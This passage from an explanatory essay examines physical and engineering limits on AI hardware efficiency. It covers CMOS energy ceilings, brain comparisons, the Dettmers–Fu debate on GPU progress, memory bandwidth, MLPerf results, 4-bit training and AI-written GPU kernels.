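Landauer's limit is therefore a poor guide to how much better real chips can get. Ho and colleagues instead estimate the best efficiency that any conventional CMOS processor could reach. They ignore leakage, which they expect to stay small, and add up two costs:

energy per operation = (energy per switch × number of switches) + (capacitance per length × wire length × number of wires × V²).

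They give each quantity a range.

| Quantity | Range | How they chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per switch | 0.03–1 aJ | Landauer's limit plus a margin for reliability |
| Switches, and wires charged, per 4-bit operation | 30–3,000 | A bare 4-bit multiplier has about 300 transistors, of which a tenth switch at a time; the top of the range allows for control circuits |
| Wire capacitance | 0.2–2 pF/cm | Today's value, or up to ten times better |
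| Wire length per switch | 12.5–190 nanometres | About 240 today |
| Voltage | 0.1–0.6 volts | About 0.7 today |

With every value at the geometric midpoint of its range, the transistors and the wires each use about 0.05 fJ per operation. Ho and colleagues repeatedly drew random values from the ranges and obtained a geometric mean of 4.7 × 10^15 FLOP/J at 4-bit precision. The standard deviation is 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of five, so roughly two thirds of their estimates should fall between 10^15 and 2.4 × 10^16 FLOP/J.

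The circuit for a simple multiplier grows with the square of the number of bits, so Ho and colleagues divide the ceiling by 16 to get 2.9 × 10^14 FLOP/J at 16 bits. The H100 reaches about 1.4 × 10^12 FLOP/J at that precision, which leaves room for a 207-fold improvement.

Nvidia rates the H100's successor, the B200, at about 2.25 × 10^15 FLOP/s at 16 bits and 9 × 10^15 at 4 bits, using 1,000 watts. The model's ideal chip would be about 130 times as energy-efficient at 16 bits and 520 times at 4 bits. The difference is larger at 4 bits because the B200 does only four times as many operations at 4 bits as at 16, while the ideal chip is assumed to do sixteen times as many for the same energy.

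Chip makers may never get close to this ceiling, because it includes the wires inside the arithmetic unit but not the longer ones to memory, and part of the range assumes transistors far smaller than any the industry plans. The industry's 2022 roadmap has the spacing between gates shrinking only from 48 to 38 nanometres by 2037, while the model allows for 2.5. However, Ho and colleagues exclude analog circuits, computing inside memory, optical links and reversible computing, all of which might exceed the ceiling.

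### A rival estimate of 100 femtojoules

Katti, Chaudhari and Jariwala (2026) cite the same paper for a far more pessimistic figure in their review, *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence*. They write that the best chips are approaching a CMOS energy floor of around 100 fJ per operation, which would leave conventional chips almost no room to improve. But 4.7 × 10^15 operations per joule works out at 0.2 fJ each, about 500 times less.

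Ho and colleagues set no such floor. In their paper, 100 fJ is the upper end of the energy needed to switch a logic gate in present-day chips. Even with every quantity in their model at its least favourable value, a 4-bit operation uses only about 44 fJ. Katti and colleagues also cite a 2019 article by Marinella and Agarwal, which may be the source of the number, but they don't say what precision it assumes.

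The review most likely mistakes present performance for a limit. Mamaluy and colleagues estimate that the most energy-efficient 8-bit digital multiplication and addition uses about 100 fJ in logic today. Ho and colleagues' figure for the physical ceiling is 4.7 × 10^15 FLOP/J, which applies to 4-bit operations.

### How the brain compares

Carlsmith's central estimate is that the brain does the equivalent of 10^15 FLOP/s. At 20 watts, that gives an efficiency of 5 × 10^13 FLOP/J, about 35 times that of the H100 at 16 bits. Ho and colleagues consider 4 bits closer to the precision of the brain's operations, and their upper limit on efficiency at 4 bits is about 94 times this estimate of the brain's efficiency.

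These ratios are only as reliable as the estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s for the brain. The brain would be less efficient than an H100 at the bottom of Carlsmith's mechanistic range (10^13 FLOP/s) and would roughly equal the 4-bit CMOS ceiling at the top (10^17 FLOP/s). Carlsmith's figure also estimates how much compute would be enough to match the brain's task performance, so dividing it by 20 watts does not measure how efficiently brain tissue computes.

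*Enabling Physical AI through Biological Principles* (Olin-Ammentorp, 2025) counts signals across synapses instead. With 500 trillion synapses, 0.7 signals a second through each and 20 watts, the brain handles about 2 × 10^13 signals per joule. (The paper prints 500 billion synapses, but only 500 trillion gives its result.) Most AI processors do fewer operations per joule than that, though some that use 4-bit or 8-bit numbers come close. This comparison treats one synaptic signal as equivalent to one arithmetic operation by convention.

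### Cannell's argument that the brain is near the limit

Jacob Cannell's *Brain Efficiency* makes the much stronger claim that the brain is already close to the best energy efficiency any practical computer could have. If so, he argues, human-level AI becomes feasible only near the end of Moore's law (the long-running growth in the number of transistors on a chip), and hardware will have to become more like a brain.

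He starts with the energy a bit needs to stand out reliably from thermal noise, which is between 0.1 and 1 electronvolt (one electronvolt is 1.6 × 10^−19 joules). He then treats a wire as a row of tiles about a nanometre long, each of which must use that much energy to pass a bit along. At one electronvolt per tile, sending a bit takes roughly 100 fJ per millimetre, which is close to what real chips use. Applying the same rule to all the brain's wiring, at 10 bits a second, gives about 1 watt, or 0.1 watts if the signals can be less reliable.

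Cannell separately treats each synapse as an analog multiplier, which represents a number by the size of a signal instead of by separate bits. He estimates that a synapse needs about 100,000 charged particles, at roughly 0.1 electronvolts each, to achieve 8-bit precision despite the noise. Across the brain, this adds another 0.1 to 1 watt. He puts the brain's actual consumption at around 10 watts, so he concludes that it is within about an order of magnitude of the limit.

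In *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses*, Steven Byrnes, who also made the single-graphics-card estimate, disputes Cannell's treatment of wires. When a transistor raises the voltage at one end of a short wire, the voltage rises almost simultaneously along the whole wire. No tile copies a bit from its neighbour, so Landauer's limit does not apply to each nanometre. Byrnes estimates that a wire could carry a reliable signal at about 0.7 millivolts. Chips use about 500 millivolts because the transistors at the end of the wire need it. Energy rises with the square of the voltage, so chips use roughly 500,000 times as much energy as the wire itself requires. Byrnes considers it a coincidence that Cannell's figure matches real chips.

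To exploit this, engineers would need a tiny voltage converter beside every transistor, or a new kind of switch that works at around a millivolt. Byrnes lists several candidates, including mechanical switches that open and close a physical contact. Researchers have demonstrated some of them in laboratories, but he does not expect chip factories to adopt them soon.

Cannell's critics also produced a counterexample during a prize contest on his claims. *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony*, written by the contest's organiser, reproduces a calculation for 100 metres of a commercial coaxial cable. With 1 watt going in at 5 gigahertz, the cable loses 0.906 watts as heat and could in theory carry 160 billion bits a second. That is less than 0.06 fJ per bit per millimetre, far below the 10 fJ that Cannell gave as the minimum even for low-voltage wires with complex error correction.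 A thick cable cannot replace the wires on a chip, but Cannell's minimum would have to hold for both if it were a physical law about wires.

*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, by DaemonicSigil, disputes the rest of the argument. A reliable bit needs a high energy barrier, but a computer can in principle recover most of that energy instead of throwing it away. Multiplication also doesn't have to be analog. By this account, the minimum energy for multiplying two 8-bit numbers digitally is under 0.32 electronvolts, compared with about 6,000 in Cannell's analysis. Cannell replied that he had meant only conventional computers, which throw the energy away, and agreed that he should state this more carefully.

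The organiser started out sympathetic to Cannell but ended up much more sceptical and thought the tile model was probably invalid. Experts consulted by the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy also disagreed about the brain's energy efficiency. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel Spring 2020* (2020), Riedel considers it very unlikely that the brain computes anywhere near Landauer's limit, and points out that some biological systems use billions of molecules to communicate about five bits. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert January 23 2020* (2020) records the more favourable view that the brain needs so much energy that evolution has presumably optimised its energy use heavily.

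These objections refute Cannell's claim of a physical limit. His claim about engineering is still partly right, because signals on chip wires will continue to use a lot of energy as long as transistors need around half a volt. But even if the brain is efficient, it does not follow that AI has to be equally efficient.

### Energy per token of text

A processor may serve dozens of people at once, so comparing watts alone is misleading. Olin-Ammentorp therefore compares the energy that people and language models use per token. People converse at 100 to 300 words a minute, or about 3 to 10 tokens a second at two tokens per word. At that rate, a 20-watt brain uses 2 to 6 joules per token. He finds that language models running on an Nvidia A10, an older processor, can use a similar amount or less.

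A rough calculation is consistent with this. The hypothetical 100-billion-parameter model from earlier needs 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token. That takes 0.14 joules at the H100's peak 16-bit efficiency, and only 1.4 joules at a tenth of the peak.

This is weak evidence that AI has caught up with people in efficiency. The models in the comparison only had to match the score of what the paper calls "ChatGPT-2", presumably the 2019 model GPT-2, which could not do skilled work. Reasoning models may also write thousands of tokens before giving a short answer. A person in conversation is also seeing, moving and deciding what is worth talking about. Olin-Ammentorp stresses that language models depend on people to turn a messy situation into a written question, and on data centres to collect enough questions to keep the processors busy.

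The gap is wider for learning. He puts the training of a leading model in 2025 at about 10^25 operations. At the H100's peak 16-bit efficiency, that would take 2 gigawatt-hours, nearly 400 times what a brain uses in 30 years. At $0.10 per kilowatt-hour, the electricity would cost only about $200,000, and the training only has to be done once for all copies of the model. Real training runs fall short of peak efficiency and so use more electricity, but even several times that cost is small for a company that trains leading models.

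### Whether inefficiency prevents advanced AI

If advanced AI needed 10,000 times as much power as a brain, it would draw 200 kilowatts. That would cost $20 an hour at $0.10 per kilowatt-hour, the US industrial price that Ho and colleagues use. According to Mamaluy and colleagues, cooling and power conversion multiply energy use by roughly 1.1 to 1.5, which would raise the cost to between $22 and $30 an hour. Many employers pay more than that for an hour of skilled work.

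The chips would cost far more than the electricity. About 286 H100s use 200 kilowatts, and at the 2023 price of $30,000 each they cost $8.6 million, or nearly $200 an hour over five years of continuous use. An AI this inefficient might be too expensive for most jobs, but it could certainly exist. A large data centre can supply even 200 megawatts, which is ten million times the brain's power.

The actual penalty could be much smaller. An H100 running at 10^15 FLOP/s uses 35 times the brain's power, and the electricity costs 7 cents an hour. Cannell's own figures are also compatible with advanced AI on existing chips. *Brain Efficiency* estimates that a GPU from 2021 has enough processing power for a brain-sized network but less than a thousandth of the memory. About 1,000 GPUs could together hold the network and run around 1,000 copies of it at once. Reading all its connections from memory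 100 times a second would take 300 kilowatts, or $30 an hour, and the copies that share each reading would split that cost.

Efficiency becomes decisive only if advanced AI needs far more computation. At 10^21 FLOP/s, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's upper estimate for the brain, H100s would draw about 700 megawatts and use $70,000 of electricity an hour. A chip at the CMOS ceiling would cut the electricity cost to about $340 an hour at 16 bits, or $21 at 4 bits. In that case, better hardware would be a prerequisite for affordable AI, and the ceiling would determine whether conventional chips could ever be efficient enough.

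Efficiency also matters much more in a machine that carries its own power. A one-kilowatt-hour battery could supply a 20-watt brain for 50 hours but an H100 for less than an hour and a half.

### Ways past the ceiling

The CMOS ceiling applies to digital chips that keep memory separate from arithmetic and discard the energy of each bit. Researchers are trying to build chips without one or more of these features.

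**Computing inside memory** avoids moving a model's parameters. One design uses a grid of tiny devices and stores each parameter as a device's conductance, or how easily current flows through it. The chip applies the inputs as voltages, and the current through each device is the voltage times the conductance. Currents that share a wire add up, so the grid performs many multiplications and additions at once without thousands of transistor switches for each one. Neural networks also tolerate small errors, which might let such circuits work below the 100 kT floor for reliable logic.

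The main obstacle is precision, because the devices vary and their conductance drifts over time. Cannell argues that the energy of an analog operation grows exponentially with its precision, and that digital multipliers start to use less energy at about 8 bits. Manufacturers also have to add unfamiliar materials to an established production process. Katti and colleagues report a working 2-kilobyte grid of one type of device. A 100-billion-parameter model at 8 bits would need 50 million times as much storage.

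**Neuromorphic chips** imitate the brain more broadly. Their artificial neurons communicate in brief spikes and use little energy when idle, and their memory sits close to the circuits that use it.

| Chip | Type | Trillion operations per joule | Trillion operations per second | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | Conventional GPU | 5.65 | 3,958 | 700 W |
| Intel Loihi 2 | Digital neuromorphic | 15 | 33.9 | 2.26 W |
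| SpiNNaker2 | Digital neuromorphic | 6.4 | 4.6 | 0.72 W |
| IBM HERMES | Analog, computes in memory | 2.48 (high precision) or 9.76 (low) | 16.1 or 63.1 | 6.49 W |

The H100 figure is Nvidia's most favourable 8-bit rating, and the table does not compare the other chips at a common precision. More importantly, the ratings measure arithmetic and are a poor guide to how much energy a chip would need to match a leading language model. The practical demonstrations in the review are much more modest, such as a Loihi chip that handled everything from vision to control on a very small drone.

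Matching the H100's rated throughput would take more than 100 Loihi 2 chips. Spiking networks are also hard to train, and the software is immature. Katti and colleagues do not expect data centres to install racks of these chips alongside GPUs soon, and see better prospects in sensors and robots. They still think analog and in-memory designs could plausibly improve efficiency 10 to 100 times over the next 10 to 20 years. Mamaluy and colleagues point out that a neuromorphic chip made of ordinary digital transistors has the same device limits as any other, so its advantage depends on how much work the task allows it to skip.

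**Optical computing** uses light to carry signals and, in some designs, to do arithmetic. Light does not have to charge a wire, so sending a signal further takes little extra energy, which makes light attractive for long connections. But Cannell puts its wavelength at about 1,000 times that of the electrons in a wire, which makes optical parts too bulky for most short connections inside a chip. Byrnes says that nobody seems to have even a roadmap for replacing more than 90% of the wiring on a chip with low-power optical links. An optical chip would therefore still use energy for conventional wires and for converting signals between light and electricity.

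**Reversible computing** recovers the energy in each bit instead of turning it into heat. If the supply voltage rises slowly, the wire's resistance dissipates less energy, and the circuit can then recover the stored charge. The loss falls to roughly CV² × RC/t, where C is the capacitance, V the voltage, R the resistance and t the charging time, so charging ten times more slowly wastes about a tenth as much energy. To get below Landauer's limit, the computer must also avoid erasing information, which means keeping intermediate results until it can undo the steps that produced them.

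Designers would have to rework their circuits so that signals arrive at the right times, and few people are trying. In the comments on DaemonicSigil's essay, Cannell describes the field as roughly one researcher and some graduate students. Wolpert told Open Philanthropy that statistical physicists regard logically reversible computing as a non-starter. At present prices, an H100 costs about ten times as much as the electricity it uses in five years, so a reversible chip that saved 90% of the energy by running ten times more slowly would make each operation far more expensive.

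## Whether AI processors have stopped improving

Conventional chips are still far from the CMOS ceiling, but manufacturers may not be able to get much closer to it. In *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, Dettmers (2025) argues that AI processors have already stopped improving in any way that matters. His main reason is that most of a processor's work is moving data, which smaller transistors do little to speed up.

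### Why moving data costs more than arithmetic

In *Hurdles on the road to AGI*, the computer architect John Hennessy (2026) lists how much energy arithmetic and fetching data typically use. Multiplying two 16-bit numbers takes 1.1 picojoules. Reading from the nearest cache, a small memory on the chip, takes 10 picojoules, and reading from the largest cache takes 100. Reading from separate memory chips takes 1,300 to 2,600. Each read delivers several numbers, and newer memory uses less energy, but even at the 5 picojoules per bit mentioned earlier, fetching one 16-bit number takes 80 picojoules, about 70 times as much as multiplying it.

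Fetching also takes time. The speed of a program therefore depends on how many operations it does for each byte it reads from memory:

attainable FLOP/s = the smaller of (peak FLOP/s) and (memory bandwidth × operations per byte).

Nvidia's H100 has a 16-bit peak of 989 × 10^12 FLOP/s and a memory bandwidth of 3.35 × 10^12 bytes per second, a ratio of about 295 operations per byte. A program that does fewer operations per byte than this leaves the arithmetic units waiting for data.

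Producing text for one user falls far short of that. Each 16-bit parameter takes up two bytes and needs two operations per token, or one operation per byte. At that ratio, the H100 can do at most 3.35 × 10^12 FLOP/s, or 0.3% of its peak.

Serving many users at once makes up for this. A model's 30 billion parameters, at 16 bits each, fill 60 gigabytes. The H100 can read all of them 56 times a second, and each read can produce one token for every user.

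| Users served at once | Operations per byte | Share of peak | Tokens per second, all users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.3% | 56 |
| 10 | 10 | 3.4% | 560 |
| 100 | 100 | 34% | 5,600 |
| 295 | 295 | 100% | 16,500 |

In this idealised case, every user still gets 56 tokens a second. Real systems do worse because the processor must also read a separate key-value cache for each user, which stores intermediate results from that user's conversation. The cache grows with the length of the input and output, according to *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026). Many recent models also divide their parameters into "experts" and use only a few of them for each token. Two users may need different experts, so fewer of the parameters read for one user can be used for the other.

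Training and reading a prompt are much easier to speed up, because the processor can work on many tokens at once. Their speed is often limited first by how fast the processor can do arithmetic.

Memory bandwidth has grown more slowly than arithmetic speed for years. Ma and Patterson report that the 64-bit arithmetic speed of Nvidia's GPUs rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while their memory bandwidth rose only 17-fold. According to Hennessy's figures for Google's AI processors, called TPUs, 16-bit speed rose 50-fold between the second and seventh generations, while bandwidth rose 12-fold. A program has to do about 312 operations per byte moved to or from memory to keep the seventh-generation chip busy, compared with 77 on the second-generation chip.

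### Dettmers's argument

Dettmers spent years developing ways to run models at low precision, and he says Nvidia's current processors implement his findings about the best number formats. Smaller transistors make arithmetic more efficient, but he says the resources needed to move data rise with the square of the distance. The caches on a chip all use the same technology, but the larger ones are slower because their data travels further. He argues that a manufacturer could easily put 10^19 FLOP/s on one chip, but no memory could supply data fast enough to keep up.

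He overstates one detail when he says that memory takes up almost all the area of a modern chip. In Hennessy's breakdown of the second-generation TPU, memory takes up 44% of the area and arithmetic 39%.

Dettmers then claims that GPUs reached their best performance per unit of cost around 2018. He attributes later gains to features that a manufacturer can add only once, such as 16-bit arithmetic, tensor cores (circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers), high-bandwidth memory (HBM, which stacks memory chips beside the processor), a unit for moving blocks of data, and finally 8-bit and 4-bit arithmetic. He thinks going below 4 bits would only trade slower computation for memory savings.

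That leaves improvements in how engineers connect processors within a rack, a cabinet of machines that work together. Dettmers expects these improvements to run out in 2026 or 2027. He thinks the software for large deployments is mostly solved and the transformer, the design behind most language models, is close to physically optimal.

The last step in Dettmers's argument is about scaling, which means improving AI by training it with more computation. He accepts that scaling works, but says each equal gain in performance takes exponentially more resources. Better GPUs used to offset this growth, he says, so steady spending produced steady progress. Without them, costs grow exponentially, and he expects scaling to become physically infeasible within one or two years. His definition of artificial general intelligence also includes physical work, and he is sceptical about robots for separate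 reasons.

The V100 of 2017 already had tensor cores, 16-bit arithmetic and HBM, so only the later items on his list can explain gains after 2018.

### Fu's reply

Dan Fu, who leads research on processor software at the cloud company Together AI, replied within days. Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarises his case. Training runs such as those for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 often use only about 20% of their processors' peak FLOP/s, and inference often uses less than 10%. Better software could recover much of the rest, and 4-bit training could bring further gains. He also argues that existing models understate what current hardware can do, because developers trained them on older processors and had not yet finished training models on clusters of more than 100,000 of the newest ones.

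Software has already recovered a great deal of performance in one important step, attention, in which a model relates each token to the others. Attention used to move an amount of data that grew with the square of the text's length. FlashAttention, a program released in 2022, reorganised the calculation so that the amount grew only in proportion to the length. According to *AutoKernel* (2026), this made attention two to four times faster, and FlashAttention's third version reached 840 × 10^12 FLOP/s on an H100, or 85% of the chip's peak. Dettmers is right that data movement dominates, but programmers can sometimes reduce it.

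New hardware also creates new bottlenecks. Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which followed the H100, doubled the speed of matrix multiplication without speeding up the circuits for exponentials as much. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains how the fourth version of FlashAttention reduces this bottleneck by approximating exponentials with polynomials, which run on faster circuits.

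The gains from raising utilisation are limited, though. Going from 20% to 100% would make training five times faster, but nobody reaches 100% over a whole training run. Reaching 60% would make it three times faster. By Dettmers's standards that is another one-time gain, but it would still equal several years of ordinary hardware progress.

The low figures for inference give Fu's argument less support. On an H100, a program that does 15 operations per byte uses at most 5% of the peak, even if its code is perfect. To raise that figure, an operator has to serve more users at once or read fewer bytes for each token. Much of the apparent waste in inference therefore comes from the memory problem that Dettmers describes.

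Later evidence supports Fu's point about newer clusters. By November 2026, SpaceX's Colossus 2 contained 110,000 GB200 and 440,000 GB300 processors, both from the Blackwell generation, according to Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Training v6.1*. Models have also improved greatly since his post, but better training methods could account for much of that.

### Performance per dollar

The 2018 peak is the easiest of Dettmers's claims to check. Epoch AI adds up the performance of the AI chips sold each quarter and divides the total by what buyers spent. Since 2023, this measure of performance per dollar has grown by about 49% a year after inflation, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. It grew by 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Blackwell.

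Lower precision cannot directly produce this growth, because Epoch AI multiplies each chip's operations per second by the length in bits of the numbers it processes. A chip that does twice as many operations on numbers half as long gets the same score.

| Chip | Performance per dollar, relative to an H100 in late 2025 |
|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 (2023 purchases) | 0.65 |
| Nvidia H100 | 1.00 |
| Nvidia GB200 | 1.76 |
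| Nvidia GB300 | 2.33 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 4.38 |
| Google TPU v6e | 5.88 |

The Amazon and Google chips score so well partly because Epoch AI prices them at what those companies pay their manufacturing partners, whereas Nvidia's prices include its large profit margin. All the scores are also based on peak speeds, which don't account for the memory limit.

These sales figures start too late to test a peak in 2018, but the V100 provides an earlier comparison. It cost about $10,000 and had a 16-bit peak of about 1.25 × 10^14 FLOP/s, or 1.25 × 10^10 FLOP/s per dollar. Epoch AI prices the H100 at $26,000 in 2025, which gives 3.8 × 10^10 FLOP/s per dollar, and the GB200's relative score implies about 6.7 × 10^10. Performance per dollar at 16 bits therefore rose more than fivefold after the supposed peak, even before adjusting for inflation.

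That is about 27% a year over seven years, the same rate that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assumed. Switching to 4-bit numbers makes the GB200 another four times faster, slightly less than the gain from all other changes combined.

The latest improvement, from the GB200 to the GB300, relied more heavily on low-precision arithmetic. NVIDIA says that the improved version of Blackwell used in the GB300 has 1.5 times the peak 4-bit speed of the original. This seems to account for the GB300's entire lead over the GB200 in the table, so a buyer who needs 16-bit arithmetic would gain little or nothing from the upgrade.

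Longer records also partly support Dettmers, because special features supplied much, though not all, of the historical improvement. Rahman, in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, finds that 16-bit speed per chip grew by 36% a year. However, Epoch AI puts the growth in raw operations per second at only about 20% a year and attributes further gains to tensor cores and lower precision.

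Memory bandwidth has improved much less. The memory specifications that Ma and Patterson list imply at most about 1.2 × 10^12 bytes per second for the V100 and about 10 × 10^12 for the first Blackwell chips, an eightfold rise. Prices per processor rose roughly 3.5-fold, so bandwidth per dollar only a little more than doubled. Bandwidth per dollar is the figure that matters for anyone producing text for a few users at a time. Shorter numbers help here too, since storing the parameters at 4 bits instead of 16 lets the processor read them four times as often.

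### Blackwell, Rubin and Google's TPU in the same test

The MLPerf tests, published by the industry organisation MLCommons, measure how fast processors run real work, which peak speeds do not. Companies train the same model to the same quality and submit their times. The November 2026 round included Rubin, Nvidia's successor to Blackwell, and Ironwood, Google's seventh-generation TPU. IT之家's *谷歌第七代自研 Ironwood TPU 交卷* collects most of the results for DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters, and the cloud company CoreWeave reports the result for 256 Rubin processors. Multiplying the number of processors in each run by its training time in minutes gives the processor time it used.

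| Processor | Number used | Minutes | Processor-minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia GB300 | 256 | 31.96 | 8,200 |
| Nvidia GB300 | 1,024 | 8.03 | 8,200 |
| Nvidia GB300 | 10,240 | 1.38 | 14,100 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 256 | 17.65 | 4,500 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 1,024 | 4.14 | 4,200 |
| Google Ironwood | 2,048 | 5.03 | 10,300 |
| Google Ironwood | 8,192 | 1.70 | 13,900 |

At the same scale, Rubin needed about half as many processor-minutes as the GB300. Both can do 4-bit arithmetic, so the gain did not come from Nvidia introducing a shorter number format. This gain is hard to reconcile with the claim that GPUs no longer improve meaningfully. Ironwood was somewhat slower per chip than the GB300 but comparable, and a buyer would also consider its price.

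The gain varies with the model being trained. CoreWeave calculates that Rubin was 2.7 times as fast as the GB200 at training DeepSeek-V3 on the same number of processors, but only 1.9 times as fast at training the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. MLCommons has not verified those ratios.

Rubin's improvement over the GB300 is smaller when measured per unit of energy. Rubin draws 2,300 watts and the GB300 draws 1,400, according to Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Inference v6.1*. If both run at their rated power, a 1.94-fold increase in training speed means 18% more work per joule. For inference, Nvidia claims that Rubin is 2.5 to 3.7 times as fast, which works out at 1.5 to 2.3 times as much work per joule.

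ServerNews' *Платформа NVIDIA Vera Rubin обошла конкурентов во всех тестах MLPerf Training v6.1* reports a far larger claim by Nvidia, that Rubin delivers more than ten times the GB300's output per watt when running the model Kimi K3 as an agent. MLCommons had not yet confirmed that result. It may reflect a workload that suits Rubin's memory and connections especially well, and is a poor guide to what other users will get.

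Before Blackwell went on sale, Rahman found in *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* that the energy efficiency of leading chips had improved by 40% a year. From the H100 to the B200, 16-bit efficiency rose by only about 60% in roughly two years, or 26% a year. Efficiency is still improving, but recent processors have gained much of their speed by using more power.

Software tuning added to these gains. Hardwareluxx reports that it raised training performance on unchanged hardware by about 20% for AMD, Nvidia's main rival in GPUs, and by 20% to 85% for Nvidia, depending on the task. An 85% gain is almost as large as the gain from a new generation of processor, which is good evidence for Fu's view that existing chips had plenty of unused capacity.

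### Training in 4 bits

When Fu listed 4-bit training as a future gain, researchers had little evidence that it worked on large models. A 4-bit number has only 16 bit patterns. In Nvidia's NVFP4 format, the positive values are 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, and each small block of numbers shares a scaling factor that stretches or shrinks these values to fit.

Training makes billions of tiny adjustments, so small rounding errors can build up. Rounding 2.25 to the nearest available value always gives 2, which is too low. Stochastic rounding instead gives 3 a quarter of the time and 2 otherwise, so the average is 2.25. Nvidia's method also mixes numbers together before rounding, which stops one unusually large value from distorting the scale for its whole block.

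In *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), Nvidia researchers trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens using 4-bit numbers. Its loss, or error at predicting text, stayed close to that of an 8-bit version, with a small gap late in training. Nvidia then used the method for much larger models. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes the largest 4-bit training run known to its developers. The average loss was less than 0.4% higher than in comparison runs at 16 bits.

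Some numbers in these models are longer than 4 bits. Nemotron 3 Ultra keeps its last 16 layers, about 15% of the network, at higher precision. In *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (2026), Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues tested whether this is necessary. An 8-billion-parameter model became unstable after 300 billion tokens when they used 4 bits in every layer. With the last 15% of the network at 16 bits, it completed a trillion tokens and finished with a loss less than 1.2% above that of the 16-bit version. A 30-billion-parameter model finished with a loss within 0.81% of its 16-bit version's.

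Agrusa and colleagues also found that short experiments can be misleading, because the ranking of methods did not settle until well past 150 billion tokens and the weaker methods often looked better at first. Side effects may also take a long time to appear. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) reports that after a trillion tokens, 4-bit training produced about three times as many parameter adjustments of exactly zero as 16-bit training did. The 16-bit model reached a similar number only after 10 trillion. Nemotron 3 Super still trained stably on up to 25 trillion tokens, but nobody has shown how the effect would change a larger run.

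Keeping some layers at 16 bits reduces the benefit. If every layer needs the same amount of arithmetic and 4-bit operations run four times as fast, the total time falls to

0.85 ÷ 4 + 0.15 = 0.36

of what it was. That makes training 2.8 times as fast as at 16 bits, and only 1.4 times as fast as it would be if every layer used 8 bits. Many developers had already moved to 8 bits, so for them 4-bit training is a useful saving rather than a transformation. Fu was right that it would work. Dettmers was probably right that there is little left to gain by shortening numbers further, given that 4 bits already causes trouble in some layers.

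### Processor code written by AI

A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation, such as attention, on a GPU. The programmer decides what data to load, in what order, and where on the chip to keep it. Few people can do this well, so many processors run slower than they could. Since 2025, AI systems have begun to take over some of this work.

Many researchers use KernelBench to test systems that write kernels. It is a set of tasks that compares new kernels with PyTorch, a widely used library for building AI models. *LLM4LLM* (2026) collects results for KernelBench's second level on an H100. A system called CUDA-L1 wrote correct kernels for 96% of the tasks, with an average speed-up of 6.6 times. Another, KernelBlaster, had an average speed-up of 10.2 times but a geometric mean of 2.6. The geometric mean gives less weight to extreme values, so a few very large speed-ups must account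 for much of KernelBlaster's average. PyTorch's standard mode is also easy to beat because it runs operations one by one, and companies seldom rely on it for their most expensive work.

FlashInfer, a library of kernels that specialists tuned for language models, is a harder test. *Harness Engineering for LLM-Driven GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) reports that AI agents working with human help produced faster kernels than FlashInfer's on a B200 in all five tasks, by factors of 1.12 to 29.68. The people supplied reference code, interpreted measurements of where running time was spent, and set strict rules for accepting new versions. Agents working alone produced slower kernels.

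*Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026) leaves even more of the programming to agents. The team wrote and tuned no kernels by hand, yet the agents produced large gains over PyTorch on a B200, using about 1.9 billion tokens. At Claude Fable 5.2's list prices, that many tokens would cost between $15,000 and $76,000, depending on the split between input and output. A company running the same kernel on thousands of processors could recover that sum quickly.

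A faster kernel doesn't speed up a whole system by the same factor. If an operation takes 20% of the running time and an agent doubles its speed, the system becomes only 11% faster. Hardwareluxx reports that coding agents now monitor and adapt kernels during training, and that this tuning contributed to the latest MLPerf results. It does not separate the agents' contribution from that of human engineers.

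Dettmers and Fu agree about much of this. In their debate on The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), Fu said agents had become useful even for writing kernels, which he considers one of the hardest programming tasks. Dettmers urged people to use agents or be left behind. He sees no contradiction with his essay, in which he says that even a superintelligent AI would fill gaps in existing technology without extending its limits. Better kernels fit that description because they bring a processor closer to its peak performance without raising that peak.

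### How much improvement is left

Memory remains the most serious obstacle. Ma and Patterson report that high-bandwidth memory (HBM) became 35% more expensive between 2023 and 2025, both per gigabyte and per unit of bandwidth, while ordinary memory got cheaper in the years up to 2025. Quadrupling the capacity of a memory chip once took three to six years, but the latest fourfold increase will take more than ten. The chip companies Cerebras and Groq tried to avoid separate memory by filling their processors with fast on-chip memory, but language models became too large for it, and both companies had to add memory outside the chip.

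Ma and Patterson propose ways to keep improving AI hardware. One is to stack flash memory, the kind used in phones, in the same way as HBM. A stack would hold about 512 gigabytes instead of 48 and deliver data equally fast. Flash wears out when a computer writes to it too often, and each read takes microseconds to begin. But a model's parameters do not change during inference, so flash could store them while HBM held the rest. Ma and Patterson also propose putting simple processors next to the memory, which could provide two to five times the usual bandwidth per watt. Stacking memory and processors vertically would shorten the wires between them but make the stack harder to cool.

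They are also less convinced than Dettmers that engineers have nearly finished optimising racks. Engineers designed the networks between processors for training, which sends large amounts of data at a time. Producing text involves many small messages, for which delay matters more than capacity, so a network designed for short delays could do better. No one has yet proved these ideas in large-scale use, so they are reasons to expect further progress but do not guarantee it.

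Hennessy shares much of Dettmers's view of the hardware. He writes that the "easy gains" are "largely harvested" and wants new algorithms, models and chip designs. Yet in his slides he tentatively puts artificial general intelligence five to ten years away.

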